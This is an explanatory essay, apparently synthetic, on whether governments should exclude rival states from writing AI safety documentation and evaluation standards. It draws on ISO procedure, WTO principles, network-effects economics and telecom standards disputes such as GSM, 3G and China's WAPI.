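# Excluding Rival States from AI Safety Standards: What Telecom Standards Disputes Show

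## How standards are made and what it means to exclude a rival

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties agree to follow when they build, describe or test something. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the signals phones use to join Wi-Fi networks, for example. Companies, experts or national delegations write them in organisations called standards bodies. Most standards are voluntary, but governments often write them into law or accept that a product meets a standard as proof that it complies with the law.

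Firms compete over what goes into standards. A company whose patented technology ends up in a standard may see its patents gain value, and a specification can suit one maker's products better than another's, as Baron and Kanevskaia (2023) explain in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*. In telecommunications, this competition became geopolitical as Chinese companies, especially Huawei, sent more and more engineers to the bodies that write mobile and internet standards. In *Promoting 5G and Future Technology Development by Supporting Global Standards*, the US lawyer Megan Brown (2020) described officials and members of Congress who believed that China was using positions in these bodies to tilt standards in its favor.

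Governments now also have to decide whether companies and experts from a rival state, meaning one they treat as a strategic adversary, may help write the standards for documenting AI systems and testing their safety. Exclusion here means any rule or practice that wholly or partly keeps those companies or experts out of standards work. How much influence they lose depends on how standards are made.

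### From proposal to publication

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, and its procedure is fairly formal. According to ISO, a standard begins as a proposal, which a technical committee's members have three months to vote on. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group of experts then revises drafts until its members agree on the best technical solution. At this stage the experts act independently, whatever country nominated them. The parent committee then takes over the draft, collects comments from its national members and revises the text until it reaches consensus.

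The whole membership takes part only at this stage. Each national body has three months to show the draft to companies, researchers and others at home, and it bases its vote on their comments. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If all 30 participating members of a committee vote, along with ten other countries, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from the 30, and 11 no votes from any of the 40 would block it. A final two-month ballot applies the same thresholds before ISO publishes the standard.

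According to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, other bodies follow roughly this sequence, but some consult the public on drafts while others consult only members or a selected group. Most bodies review each standard at least every five years, and AI standards will probably need faster revision. A participant who misses the first edition may therefore be able to contribute to a later one, if the rules still allow it.

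Drafting and chairing probably influence a standard more than voting does. A small group settles most of the wording before any national vote, so a company barred from drafting loses more than one barred from voting. Working group chairs also have a good deal of discretion. They judge when a group has reached consensus, and in some bodies they decide whether to call a vote. Baron and Kanevskaia note that some chairs can delay or even stall a discussion.

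### Four ways to organise a standards body

Baron and Kanevskaia distinguish four models of governance, which real organisations often mix.

The first kind of standards body is made up of national delegations. Examples are ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. Each country has an equal vote, but a national position at the ITU expresses the interests of a state, whereas at ISO it reflects agreement mainly among domestic industry. To exclude a rival completely from such a body, the other members would have to remove a country, which no single government can do on its own authority.

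In the second model, regional standards bodies form a global partnership. One example is the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G mobile networks. Brown counted seven regional partners and around 600 member companies and other organisations. A company joins through a regional body it belongs to, and because one of the partners is Chinese, a Chinese manufacturer can take part without joining a Western body. The rules are also meant to balance regions and commercial interests. For example, a working group's chair and vice-chair normally may not come from the same region or the same group of companies.

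The third model is the professional association. At the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose 802.11 group writes the Wi-Fi specifications, engineers take part as individuals, though they may speak for their employers. A government that wanted to exclude a rival would have to target individual engineers or the firms that pay them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, is an example of the fourth type, an informal group of individual experts. It has no formal membership requirements, conducts much of its business on mailing lists and takes no formal votes. Participants are supposed to give their own views rather than their employer's. Because the IETF has no membership to cancel, a government that wanted to keep a rival out would have to work indirectly, for example by restricting what its own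 companies may share.

The same policy can therefore have quite different effects at different standards bodies. A ban that is easy to write for a European body may have no equivalent at the IETF, and at 3GPP it would need cooperation from partners that do not want to give it.

### What the World Trade Organization expects

Trade law gives standards bodies a reason to stay open. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments, with exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. It then matters which standards count as international. In November 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for making them, and their full text appears in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017). In brief:

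- Transparency: interested parties in all WTO members can easily obtain information on planned work, proposals and results, and have time to comment in writing.
- Openness: relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from proposing work to voting.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
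- Effectiveness and relevance: standards answer real regulatory and market needs, avoid distorting the global market and, where possible, specify performance instead of design.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- The development dimension: bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

Exclusion directly conflicts with openness, since China is a WTO member. It also strains impartiality, which under the 2000 text covers access to the work and to documents. Rules against sharing information also strain transparency. Exclusion indirectly weakens coherence if the excluded party responds by setting up a competing effort. The other two principles are largely irrelevant, although a rival could argue that a standard written without it distorts the market.

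A body that breaks these principles can still publish standards, but they may not count as international standards under WTO rules. Mexico relied on a standard from an international dolphin conservation agreement when it challenged US rules for "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. On 16 May 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, refused to treat that text as an international standard because the organization behind it was not open to all WTO members, according to the trade-law commentary *Tuna* (2012). The case note *United States—Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna* (2013) reports that the tribunal drew on the 2000 principles.

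The lesson applies best to bodies that want global standing. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents the two organizations' procedures as a safeguard for the six principles. A regional body may not need the international label. If it accepts losing the label, it still has to consider whether countries in neither rival camp will want to use its standards.

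### Interoperability, documentation and evaluation

Nearly all experience with excluding rivals comes from interoperability standards, which let products from different makers work together. A 5G phone from one company connects to a base station from another because both follow the same specification. If they followed different ones, the connection would fail.

AI safety depends more on two other kinds of standard. One is the documentation standard, which sets out what a developer records and reports about a model. For example, it might require a company about to release a chatbot to state where the training data came from, which dangerous abilities it tested for, what the tests found and which known failures it has not fixed. If a second company uses a different form, both models still work, but readers find it harder to compare them. A developer that sells in two markets with different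 forms may have to fill in both.

Evaluation standards specify how to test a system and report the result. Suppose two laboratories ask the same model a set of questions about growing a dangerous virus, with its safeguards switched off. The model has a 20 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. The first laboratory allows one attempt and reports a score of about 20 percent. The second allows ten and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, so it reports about 89 percent. Both scores are correct, but a regulator who saw only the scores could think they came from two very different models. A shared standard for the number of attempts would remove the confusion.

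So a split in AI safety standards would look more like duplicate paperwork, or a foreign regulator refusing a test certificate, than a phone that cannot find a network.

### Forms of exclusion, from strongest to weakest

A membership ban is the most complete form of exclusion. The European Commission proposed one in January 2026, in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Article 100(4)(a) of the draft would bar "high-risk suppliers" from developing or assessing European standards and from consultations and decisions about them, according to a summary by DIN (2026), the German standards institute. The Commission would first designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, taking into account their cyber-related laws and practices (Van den Bossche, 2026, *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*). A company established in or controlled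 from such a country would then count as high-risk under the definition in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The ban covers standards work tied to the Commission's requests, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*, so it seems not to affect a standards body's other projects. In July 2026 the proposal was still in the legislative process, and Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) described disagreement over how far the EU may act in a field so close to national security.

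Under an information-release ban, the rival keeps its seat, but others may not disclose certain technology to it. The main instrument is the US Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may release controlled goods and technology without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. The other participants bear the legal burden. Before explaining a proposal, an engineer from an American firm has to know whether the explanation needs a licence. This can disrupt a meeting more than banning the rival from attending, because participants need to explain their positions to each other to reach consensus.

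Losing the vote is a milder penalty. The rival's experts could still read drafts, argue and submit text, but its vote would not count. Under ISO's thresholds, one country's vote seldom decides the outcome. In the example above, a country opposed to a draft would need ten allies to block it. Losing the vote would matter more where votes also choose the chairs.

The weakest form of exclusion, measured by the formal rights it removes, is a club that never invites the rival. Governments or companies that trust each other agree on methods among themselves, as in the international network of AI safety institutes, which began without China. The rival loses no rights and can still participate in the open bodies. But if the club's members settle everything important before they go to an open body, the rival may have less influence than a participant without a vote.

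### Two claims and how to test them

Supporters of exclusion claim that it makes standards more secure. That claim is separate from the worry about market share that influences much of the American debate Brown describes, since a standard that helps Huawei sell equipment could still be technically sound. It is also separate from the European Commission's aim of reducing Europe's dependence on high-risk suppliers, which concerns whose equipment runs in a network, not whether those suppliers endanger a standard by helping to write it.

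A rival's experts could weaken a standard by planting a flaw in the text or by defending one that others want to remove. Documented cases of this would support the claim that their participation makes standards less secure, and so would a better security record for specifications written by closed groups. Evidence against the claim would include serious flaws that survived for years in closed specifications, and cases in which outsiders, including the rival's own researchers, found and repaired flaws in open ones. Successful sabotage may leave no trace, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none occurred.

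The rival might also learn something valuable from the discussions. But standards bodies publish their results, so exclusion can protect drafts and conversations but not the finished text. This part of the claim therefore holds only if the meetings reveal something useful that the published standard does not.

Critics claim that exclusion causes fragmentation, meaning separate standards for the same purpose that are incompatible or that the other side does not recognise. Baron and Kanevskaia warn that it could split both the technical standards and the institutions that make them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of the bodies that would have to apply the EU ban, argued that the ban could end up weakening Europe's competitiveness and global influence, Resilience Media reported.

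The critics' claim would be supported if, after an exclusion, a rival standard appeared and drew in third countries, or if the two sides stopped accepting each other's test results. The claim looks weaker if excluded firms keep building to the common standard and third countries keep adopting it.

Timing alone doesn't show whether exclusion caused a split. China wanted to depend less on foreign technology and backed home-grown alternatives for 3G and 4G long before the United States restricted Huawei, so some separation would probably have happened anyway. Blaming exclusion requires showing that the split went further or came sooner than it would have under the rival's existing plans.

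## What economic theory predicts when standards split

The critics' warning about fragmentation is based on network effects, the economists' term for how some products become more useful as more people use them. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and it becomes more useful with each person its owner can call.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described several ways a product can become more valuable as more people use it. Telephone users benefit directly because they can call more people. Computer buyers benefit indirectly because a popular machine attracts more software. Car buyers benefit through repair service, and foreign carmakers at first sold less because buyers knew their service networks were thin. In each case, the benefit depends on how many people own compatible products, whoever made them. Two firms' phone customers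 therefore form one network if the systems connect and two smaller ones if they don't.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y). Here r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects the network to have, and v(y) is the extra value of a network that size. Buyers have to guess y because they choose before they know what others will do. If they all expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which can make it dominate. A market with incompatible products can therefore have several equilibria. When all products are compatible, there is only one equilibrium, and people buy more in total than they would with less compatibility.

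### Tipping and lock-in

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first, and a good offer or a chance event can put one ahead. Newcomers then join that network because it is ahead, and the market "tips" towards it. After that, even a better rival has trouble entering. Users who have bought equipment or trained staff for one standard are locked in, because leaving would cost them money and cut them off from everyone who stays.

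The first users to switch to a new standard bear most of the temporary cost of incompatibility, since few others use it yet. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that this can keep users on an old standard for too long. Users can also switch too readily, because they may ignore the loss to those they leave behind on the old standard. Once two blocs have trained testers and written laws around their own standards, readmitting a rival doesn't by itself undo the split, because someone still has to bear the cost of switching first.

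Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects without market failure. For example, a company that owns a network can pay early users to join. That remedy looks weak between rival states, since nobody owns both standards and no court can force both governments to keep a bargain. But economists also dispute the evidence that markets tip towards inferior standards. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that settling this dispute would require something like a randomly assigned head start, which is hard to find.

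### A split in numbers

Suppose a standard has 40 users in bloc A, 30 in bloc B and 30 in countries outside both blocs. Each user gains an amount b from every user of the same standard, including themselves for simplicity. Now suppose A excludes B, and B writes its own standard.

| Outcome | Each user in A | Each user in B | Each user in third countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared standard | 100b | 100b | 100b | 10,000b |
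| Split, third countries follow A | 70b | 30b | 70b | 5,800b |
| Split, third countries follow B | 40b | 60b | 60b | 5,200b |

When A excludes B, each user in A loses 30b if third countries follow A and 60b if they follow B. Exclusion benefits A only if its security gain per user is larger than that loss. If A thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the gain has to exceed 45b on average. If third countries follow B, A's users lose more than B's do.

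If third countries decide together and care only about network size, they will join A, because each of their users would get 70b there and 60b with B. If each user decides separately, expectations matter again, because a user in a third country does better with B if at least 20 of the other 29 choose it. B could also offer a subsidy. Just over 10b per user, or about 300b in all, would make up for B's smaller network, and B's existing users would gain 900b from the newcomers. But A's users would lose 1,200b if the third countries chose B, so A could afford to outbid B.

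The example assumes that every additional user adds the same value. Katz and Shapiro assumed, more realistically, that each one adds less than the last. If a network of y users is worth 10√y × b to each of them, the full network is still worth 100b, but A's users lose about 16b or 37b instead of 30b or 60b. The table therefore probably overstates the damage when both sides of a split are very large.

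### Why b is smaller for AI safety standards

For mobile phones, b can be large. Before Europe adopted the common GSM standard, service stopped at national borders because systems were incompatible, as Tan (2001) recounts in *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting*. Documentation and evaluation standards don't connect devices, so b is probably much smaller for them.

This can reverse the answer. Suppose exclusion gives each user in A security worth €5. If b is €1, each user loses €30 if third countries follow A and €60 if they don't, so exclusion isn't worthwhile. If b is 10 cents, the loss is €3 or €6, so exclusion is worthwhile only if third countries follow A. If b is one cent, exclusion is worthwhile either way, before counting other costs.

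Research on standards supports treating telecom standards and AI evaluation standards differently. *The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth* (Heikkilä, Ali-Vehmas and Rissanen, 2022) associates network effects with compatibility and interoperability standards in particular. *Economics of Standardization Update* (2010), a British government report, lists eight purposes of standards, including measurement, quality, and health and safety. It also lists eight economic channels through which standards work, including network effects, precision, trust and lower transaction costs. An AI evaluation standard probably works mostly through the last three.

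Even so, b isn't zero. A test score is more informative when many other models have taken the same test, and an auditor who learns a widely used standard can serve more clients. These benefits probably level off fairly soon, since a regulator who can already compare a new model with 50 others learns little from a 51st.

Most of the harm from a split comes from duplicate testing, lost sales and certificates that are hard to compare. If a full safety evaluation costs €1 million, 20 developers each sell one new model a year in both blocs, and neither bloc accepts the other's tests, the second round of testing would cost €20 million a year, regardless of how many users the blocs have. A developer whose certificate isn't recognised could lose more than the price of the test if it delays a release or skips the smaller market. A third country that receives a model certified in one bloc and another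 certified in the other may also be unable to tell which is safer.

It is unclear how much such barriers reduce trade in practice. In *International Standards and Trade*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed the evidence and found that national standards sometimes reduced trade and sometimes increased it. The review therefore gave only qualified support to the common view that national standards act as barriers.

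Governments also have more reason to exclude foreign standards when network effects are weak. In *Standardization Policy and International Trade*, Gandal and Shy (2000) studied governments that can form "standardization unions", whose members recognise each other's standards. Gandal and Shy assume that firms must pay an extra cost to sell in a country that doesn't recognise their standard. In their model, two countries can gain by forming a union that refuses to recognise a third country's standard if these costs are fairly large, but all countries recognise all standards if network effects are significant.

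The two countries gain whether or not their standards are more secure, so a government's eagerness to exclude a rival is poor evidence that exclusion improves security. Katz and Shapiro found that companies may similarly be too quick to make their products compatible only with each other, because they ignore the losses of the firms left outside.

### Converters between standards

A split does less damage if a converter lets the two standards work together, as a travel adapter does for electrical plugs. If third countries in the example follow A and the converter preserves 80 percent of the value of contact between the two networks, each A user's loss falls from 30b to 6b, plus a share of the converter's cost. Total value rises from 5,800b to 9,160b before subtracting that cost.

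Users can also adopt both standards, which economists call multi-homing. A third-country user who already follows A's standard would gain 30b by adding B's, and would do so if adding it cost less than that.

Converters appeal to rivals because they don't have to agree on a common design. Farrell and Simcoe point out that each side can publish its specification and let the other build the converter. But a company may try to block a converter. When Atari built one that let its customers play Nintendo games, Nintendo stopped it by asserting intellectual property rights based on a chip in each game.

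Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that a technology's only supplier may have reason to make conversion costly, and that converters can make the overall outcome worse. One possible reason is that a cheap but imperfect converter weakens the pressure to agree on a single standard. Competing firms, however, will agree to supply converters cheaply unless network effects are very large, according to *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a study of information technology markets. Governments that distrust each other may be less willing to cooperate.

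For documentation standards, a converter could be a table that maps one form onto the other. If the sources of training data go in item 4 of A's form and item 9 of B's, the developer copies the answer across. The table can't supply information that nobody recorded, though. If only B requires developers to report known failures that remain unfixed, a developer may be able to fill in A's form from B's, but can't complete B's form from A's alone.

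Test scores are harder to convert, because a regulator who knows only a model's single-attempt score can't work out its ten-attempt score. The model in the earlier example scored about 20 percent with one attempt at each question and 89 percent with ten. But a model that always answers the same fifth of the questions correctly and always fails the rest scores 20 percent with one attempt or ten.

The regulator could estimate both from a record of repeated attempts at each question. Two blocs could then keep separate standards and still compare many results, if they shared the underlying records. They might reasonably refuse to share records for questions about growing a dangerous virus.

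Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's certificates for its own market. This saves the cost of a second test, and no scores have to be translated. But both governments must be willing and must trust each other's laboratories, which will be difficult for a government that has just excluded the other on security grounds. A mapping table requires less trust because anyone can check it against the two published standards, but it can't show whether a developer filled in the form honestly.

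### Retaliation, patents and harm across borders

The example leaves out retaliation by B, which may shut A's companies out of its own standards work or market. A's loss from retaliation has little to do with b, so exclusion could do A serious harm even if the standard has almost no network effect. In the World Bank working paper *Trade Negotiations in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Kubota argues that payments between countries can reduce the inefficiency that network effects cause in trade, and that countries should reach multilateral agreements before regional blocs form. Such payments seem unlikely once two rivals have begun to retaliate.

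Standards bodies often require participants to disclose patents that a standard depends on and to license them on reasonable terms, but they can't protect users from patent holders who don't take part, as Farrell and Simcoe note. Excluding a company may therefore free it from these obligations while others still need its technology. This matters a great deal for mobile networks but probably much less for a form that describes training data.

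Cross-border safety harms could change the result most for AI. B's use of a different phone standard does little harm to people in A, but a badly tested AI model from B might help someone attack A's computer networks or start an epidemic that reaches A. If exclusion cuts B's developers off from good tests, A could have a safer standard at home but face more danger from abroad, and its security gain might be negative. If B's experts had instead been weakening the shared tests, excluding them would help every country that still used the tests.

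## What earlier splits in mobile and wireless standards cost

Mobile phone standards have split several times since the 1980s, and Wi-Fi nearly did. Commercial rivalry, patents and industrial policy caused most of these splits, and none began with a government barring a rival from a standards body. They are therefore better evidence of what a split costs than of whether exclusion causes one.

In the 1980s, governments usually chose one technical standard for each band of radio frequencies, partly to prevent interference and partly because a single standard made equipment cheaper, according to the book chapter *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015). The United States ended up with one nationwide analogue phone system, while Europe had six major ones. Tan notes that the French and Italian systems never left their home markets.

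### Europe unites and the United States divides

The two sides swapped places in the second generation, when phones became digital. In 1982 the Dutch and Nordic telephone administrations proposed a common European system, and a study group called Groupe Spécial Mobile, or GSM, began work on it. Agreement took five years. The French and German administrations favoured a design owned by one manufacturer, Alcatel-SEL, and the others would accept only a new design. In September 1987 operators from 13 countries promised to deploy the compromise. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, credits the system's success to this patient coordination between public and private bodies. GSM reached the market in 1992 and had more than a million European users by the end of 1993.

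The US Federal Communications Commission had imposed a single analogue standard but let operators choose their own digital one. In 1989 the industry association voted for TDMA, which gives each call its own time slots on a shared channel. Qualcomm, a young San Diego company, then persuaded the association to also consider CDMA, which lets many calls use the same frequencies at the same time and tells them apart by code. A CDMA standard followed in July 1993. Other operators brought in GSM from Europe, so in most American markets three major carriers used three different standards.

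Most countries outside the two regions chose GSM, the European standard. By January 1999 more than 120 countries had chosen GSM, 24 had chosen CDMA and 12 had chosen the American version of TDMA. Tan argues that foreign operators saw GSM as the safer choice because even American carriers couldn't decide which of their own standards to back.

Within the United States, the split did less harm to customers than one might expect, because the networks were interconnected. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) explains that a customer of one network could easily call a customer of another. *A new fight*, the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson's own history of the period, claims that conflicting standards often made it impossible for Americans to phone each other, but that seems wrong, or at least exaggerated. In the terms of the previous section, interconnection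 was a very good converter because it preserved the most valuable network effect, being able to reach everyone, even though the handsets were incompatible.

The remaining cost fell mainly on companies. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, point out that operators and equipment makers lost economies of scale, while only travellers were likely to notice that a phone didn't work elsewhere. Some operators also paid for two networks. AT&T Wireless, for example, built a GSM network in addition to its TDMA one.

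Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, studied 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They estimated that competition between incompatible analogue systems slowed the growth of mobile use by 6 to 7 percent a year in their more detailed models. If 20 percent of a country's potential users would have had a mobile phone after ten years with one system, the model implies about 12 percent with competing systems.

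That estimate is uncertain, because only 13 of the 118 countries with analogue networks had competing systems, and the effect disappeared in one version of the model. The estimates for digital networks also pointed to slower growth with competing systems, but only eight countries had them, too few for a firm answer. *Entry, standards and competition* (2005), a later statistical study of second-generation phones, associated a single standard with earlier launches and faster adoption, but also with weaker price competition. Cabral and Kretschmer observed in *Standards battles and public policy* that American adoption, after lagging, later reached a level similar to Europe's.

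GSM's success somewhat weakens the case against exclusion, because it began as a regional project among European administrations and most of the world still adopted it. Being early and united seems to have mattered more than including every country. The side that lost ground was divided internally, but a bloc that excludes a rival can still be united. Timing also helped GSM a great deal. Every European country already had a GSM operator when the American regulator finished its first auction of frequencies for the new digital services in March 1995. The adoption figures can't separate the benefit of a single standard from the benefit of a head start.

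### The 1998 fight over the third generation

The third generation of mobile standards was supposed to end these splits. The ITU had been working since 1985 towards a system that would let people use the same handset anywhere in the world. In January 1998 the European standards body ETSI chose wideband CDMA (WCDMA), a technology backed by Ericsson and Nokia. It used the principle that Qualcomm had championed, but it wasn't compatible with existing CDMA networks. In March an American committee adopted the framework for CDMA2000, which was compatible with those networks.

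The designs differed in a few technical parameters, but a lot of money depended on them. An operator with a CDMA network could move to CDMA2000 by replacing some radio equipment and upgrading its software. Cabral and Salant note that either new standard cost a GSM operator about the same. WCDMA therefore removed a head start that Qualcomm's customers would otherwise have had. Gandal and colleagues suggest that this may be why European companies preferred it.

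Qualcomm had little power to stop ETSI, which weighted votes by members' revenue in Europe, where Qualcomm had no significant revenue, and required 71 percent for a decision. Of the cases before 2019, this comes closest to a Western standards body excluding a foreign company. It resembles the milder form of exclusion, in which a participant can speak but its vote hardly counts.

But Qualcomm had patents, and Hjelm's *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* describes how it used them. In late April 1998 it told ETSI that it would withhold its CDMA technology unless the new standard worked with existing CDMA networks. In October it made the same threat at the ITU, whose rules block a recommendation if the holder of a necessary patent refuses to license it. A company with almost no influence in ETSI could therefore hold up the global standard. In December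 the ITU warned that it would consider only TDMA proposals if the dispute wasn't settled by the end of the year.

Ericsson denied that WCDMA infringed Qualcomm's patents and had claims of its own, and the two companies had been in court since 1995. Qualcomm also accused Europe of designing WCDMA to keep its technology out. By the end of 1998 this had become a trade dispute between governments. Four senior American officials, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, wrote to the European Commission to complain. Another official told The New York Times that the Europeans seemed to want to repeat what they had done with GSM, by getting to market first and making the standard compulsory. But according to Ericsson, one of the four American proposals to the ITU was identical to the European one, so the two camps weren't purely national.

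The fight ended with a deal in March 1999. At a meeting in Fortaleza, Brazil, the ITU's experts agreed on one flexible standard with a choice of radio methods. On 25 March Ericsson and Qualcomm settled their lawsuits, licensed their patents to each other and agreed to support a single CDMA standard with three optional modes. Ericsson also bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. The ITU's experts approved the detailed specifications on 5 November.

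Although 3G was officially a single world standard, it included two main incompatible technologies, each maintained by a separate organisation. 3GPP, whose first five partners came from Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea, developed WCDMA, while a separate partnership called 3GPP2 maintained the American technology, CDMA2000. The EU eventually agreed to allow any technology in the ITU family, but this changed little because most European operators wanted WCDMA anyway. Cabral and Salant add that European regulators had allocated frequencies in a way that made CDMA2000 hard to deploy, and that as of 2009 no operator in Europe had deployed it in the 3G bands.

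Hjelm reports that the dispute delayed the standard and troubled operators around the world. The ITU's own timetable seems to have slipped only modestly, since it reached its compromise in the month it had planned to finish evaluating the proposals. Europe's choice of standard may have delayed 3G more than the argument about it did. The EU wanted 3G services by the end of 2002, and no operator there met the deadline with WCDMA. By the end of January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million users worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. CDMA2000 had an advantage because its operators were mostly upgrading networks they already had, but the comparison still shows that a bloc can agree on one standard early and be slow to use it.

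### What the rivalry did for innovation

If the American regulator had imposed a digital standard in 1989, it would probably have chosen TDMA, because CDMA was still far from commercial use. It didn't impose one, which gave Qualcomm time to show that CDMA worked. CDMA networks later offered more and better data services than GSM networks, according to Gandal and colleagues, and both main 3G standards used CDMA. The American split may well have slowed the spread of 2G phones but led to better 3G ones.

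Cabral and Salant built a mathematical model of why this might happen. In it, two firms each decide how much to spend improving their technology. If they share a standard, an improvement by either benefits both, so each is tempted to let the other pay for the research. With separate standards, a firm that makes a breakthrough can demand better terms when the two later agree on a common standard.

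Suppose the current common standard is worth 60 to each firm and an improved one would be worth 100. Each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of developing the improvement. Under a shared standard, a firm's own success matters only if the other fails, so it is worth 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. Under separate standards, if only one firm has the improvement when they negotiate, it gets 110 and the other gets 90. A firm's success is therefore worth 0.5 × (110 − 60) if the other fails plus 0.5 × (100 − 90) if the other succeeds. This comes to 30, so each firm has 50 percent more to gain from research under separate standards.

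This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how much of CDMA's progress it explains. The result also depends on firms gaining little from agreeing on a standard immediately, and on a shared standard staying shared permanently. Cabral and Kretschmer reach a related conclusion about governments that don't know which of two standards is better. In their model, a government that cares only about current users should support the leading standard, while one that cares only about future users should wait and then support the trailing one, to keep the choice open for longer.

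Critics of exclusion therefore can't assume that every split brings only losses. But CDMA didn't depend on excluding anyone. Ericsson was among the manufacturers that backed the American industry's evaluation of the options, and Gandal and colleagues describe the American process as completely open to European and Asian firms. The standards competed for customers after their supporters had worked in the same organisations.

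### WAPI, China's alternative for Wi-Fi security

China's first big challenge to a Western wireless standard was over how Wi-Fi networks encrypt data and check who is allowed to connect. Two Chinese government standards required equipment to use a Chinese method called WAPI, which was incompatible with the international Wi-Fi standard. The government issued them in May 2003 and planned to make them compulsory on 1 December, but in November it postponed the deadline to June 2004, according to an American industry representative's timeline in Rollins (2004), *WAPI*.

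Beijing said it was worried about Wi-Fi's security. The concern wasn't absurd, but Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, found it unclear whether WAPI was any more secure. Voo and Creemers (2021), in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, later judged that Wi-Fi protected privacy better but performed slightly worse. The commercial advantage was clearer, since foreign manufacturers could get access to WAPI only by working with Chinese companies the government had chosen. Cromer counted two dozen of these companies, while Mark (2004), in *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI*, reported about half a dozen.

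In this case, China was the one restricting access to a standard, and foreign companies fought back. In February 2004 the American wireless industry asked the Bush administration to take a tougher line. Updegrove (2006) recalled in *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)* that Intel and Broadcom said they wouldn't make WAPI equipment and that Secretary of State Colin Powell intervened personally. On 21 April, after a day of talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004).

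China then tried to make WAPI an international standard through ISO, where it had the same formal rights as any other member. It asked for the fast-track procedure, which the IEEE's improved security standard, 802.11i, was also using, but ISO moved WAPI to a slower one. In February 2005 the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Sulzbach, near Frankfurt, and accused ISO of favouritism, as Network Computing's *China Walks Out Of Wireless LAN Security Talks* reported. In October ISO decided to put both proposals to a six-month ballot in which members could approve either, both or neither, according to Government Technology.

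WAPI lost the vote that closed in March 2006. InformationWeek reported that 86 percent of members supported 802.11i and 22 percent supported WAPI. One of the voters' main objections was that China hadn't been open enough about WAPI's security protocols.

China appealed. RCPmag's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006) reported that the agency promoting WAPI accused the IEEE of a conspiracy. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reported that the agency said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, and that it blamed Intel for dominating the process. In June the Chinese delegation walked out of the appeal meeting in the Czech Republic as well, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

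These complaints seem only partly fair. There was a slower track, and it must have looked bad to a delegation that already suspected ISO of bias. But the later ballot gave both proposals the same chance, and the more serious accusations came from WAPI's own promoters. Procedural tricks also could not easily explain a margin of 64 percentage points, especially when members could have voted for both proposals.

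The split that WAPI threatened never fully happened, so its cost is hard to estimate. The main harms were probably uncertainty for manufacturers and several years of diplomatic quarrelling. China kept returning to the same ISO/IEC committee even after two walkouts and a crushing defeat. In October 2008 it was still arguing there for a stand-alone standard, in China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008). A year later it submitted a new proposal there, according to a letter from the IEEE 802.11 Working Group. China might have behaved differently if it had been unable to come back and try again, but the WAPI case doesn't show whether it would have.

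### TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard

China also wanted its own mobile phone standard. It was among the countries that submitted 3G proposals to the ITU by June 1998, during the dispute between Ericsson and Qualcomm. Its technology, TD-SCDMA, let a phone and a base station take turns transmitting on the same frequencies, whereas the main version of WCDMA used a separate band for each direction.

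China's motive was mostly industrial. It hoped that home-grown standards would give its companies an advantage in promising industries. Voo and Creemers describe how the government used regulation to push operators and manufacturers towards TD-SCDMA.

Gong and Zhang write in *China’s Evolution in International Standardization* that China licensed its home-grown standard, TD-SCDMA, five to ten years after the Western standards were licensed. They add that its limited performance held back the building and use of networks, and that it was never adopted internationally. Chinese users therefore got late and fairly weak service on those networks, and the equipment had little export market. Voo and Creemers think that compulsory home-grown standards may also have raised Chinese companies' costs and made it harder for them to sell abroad.

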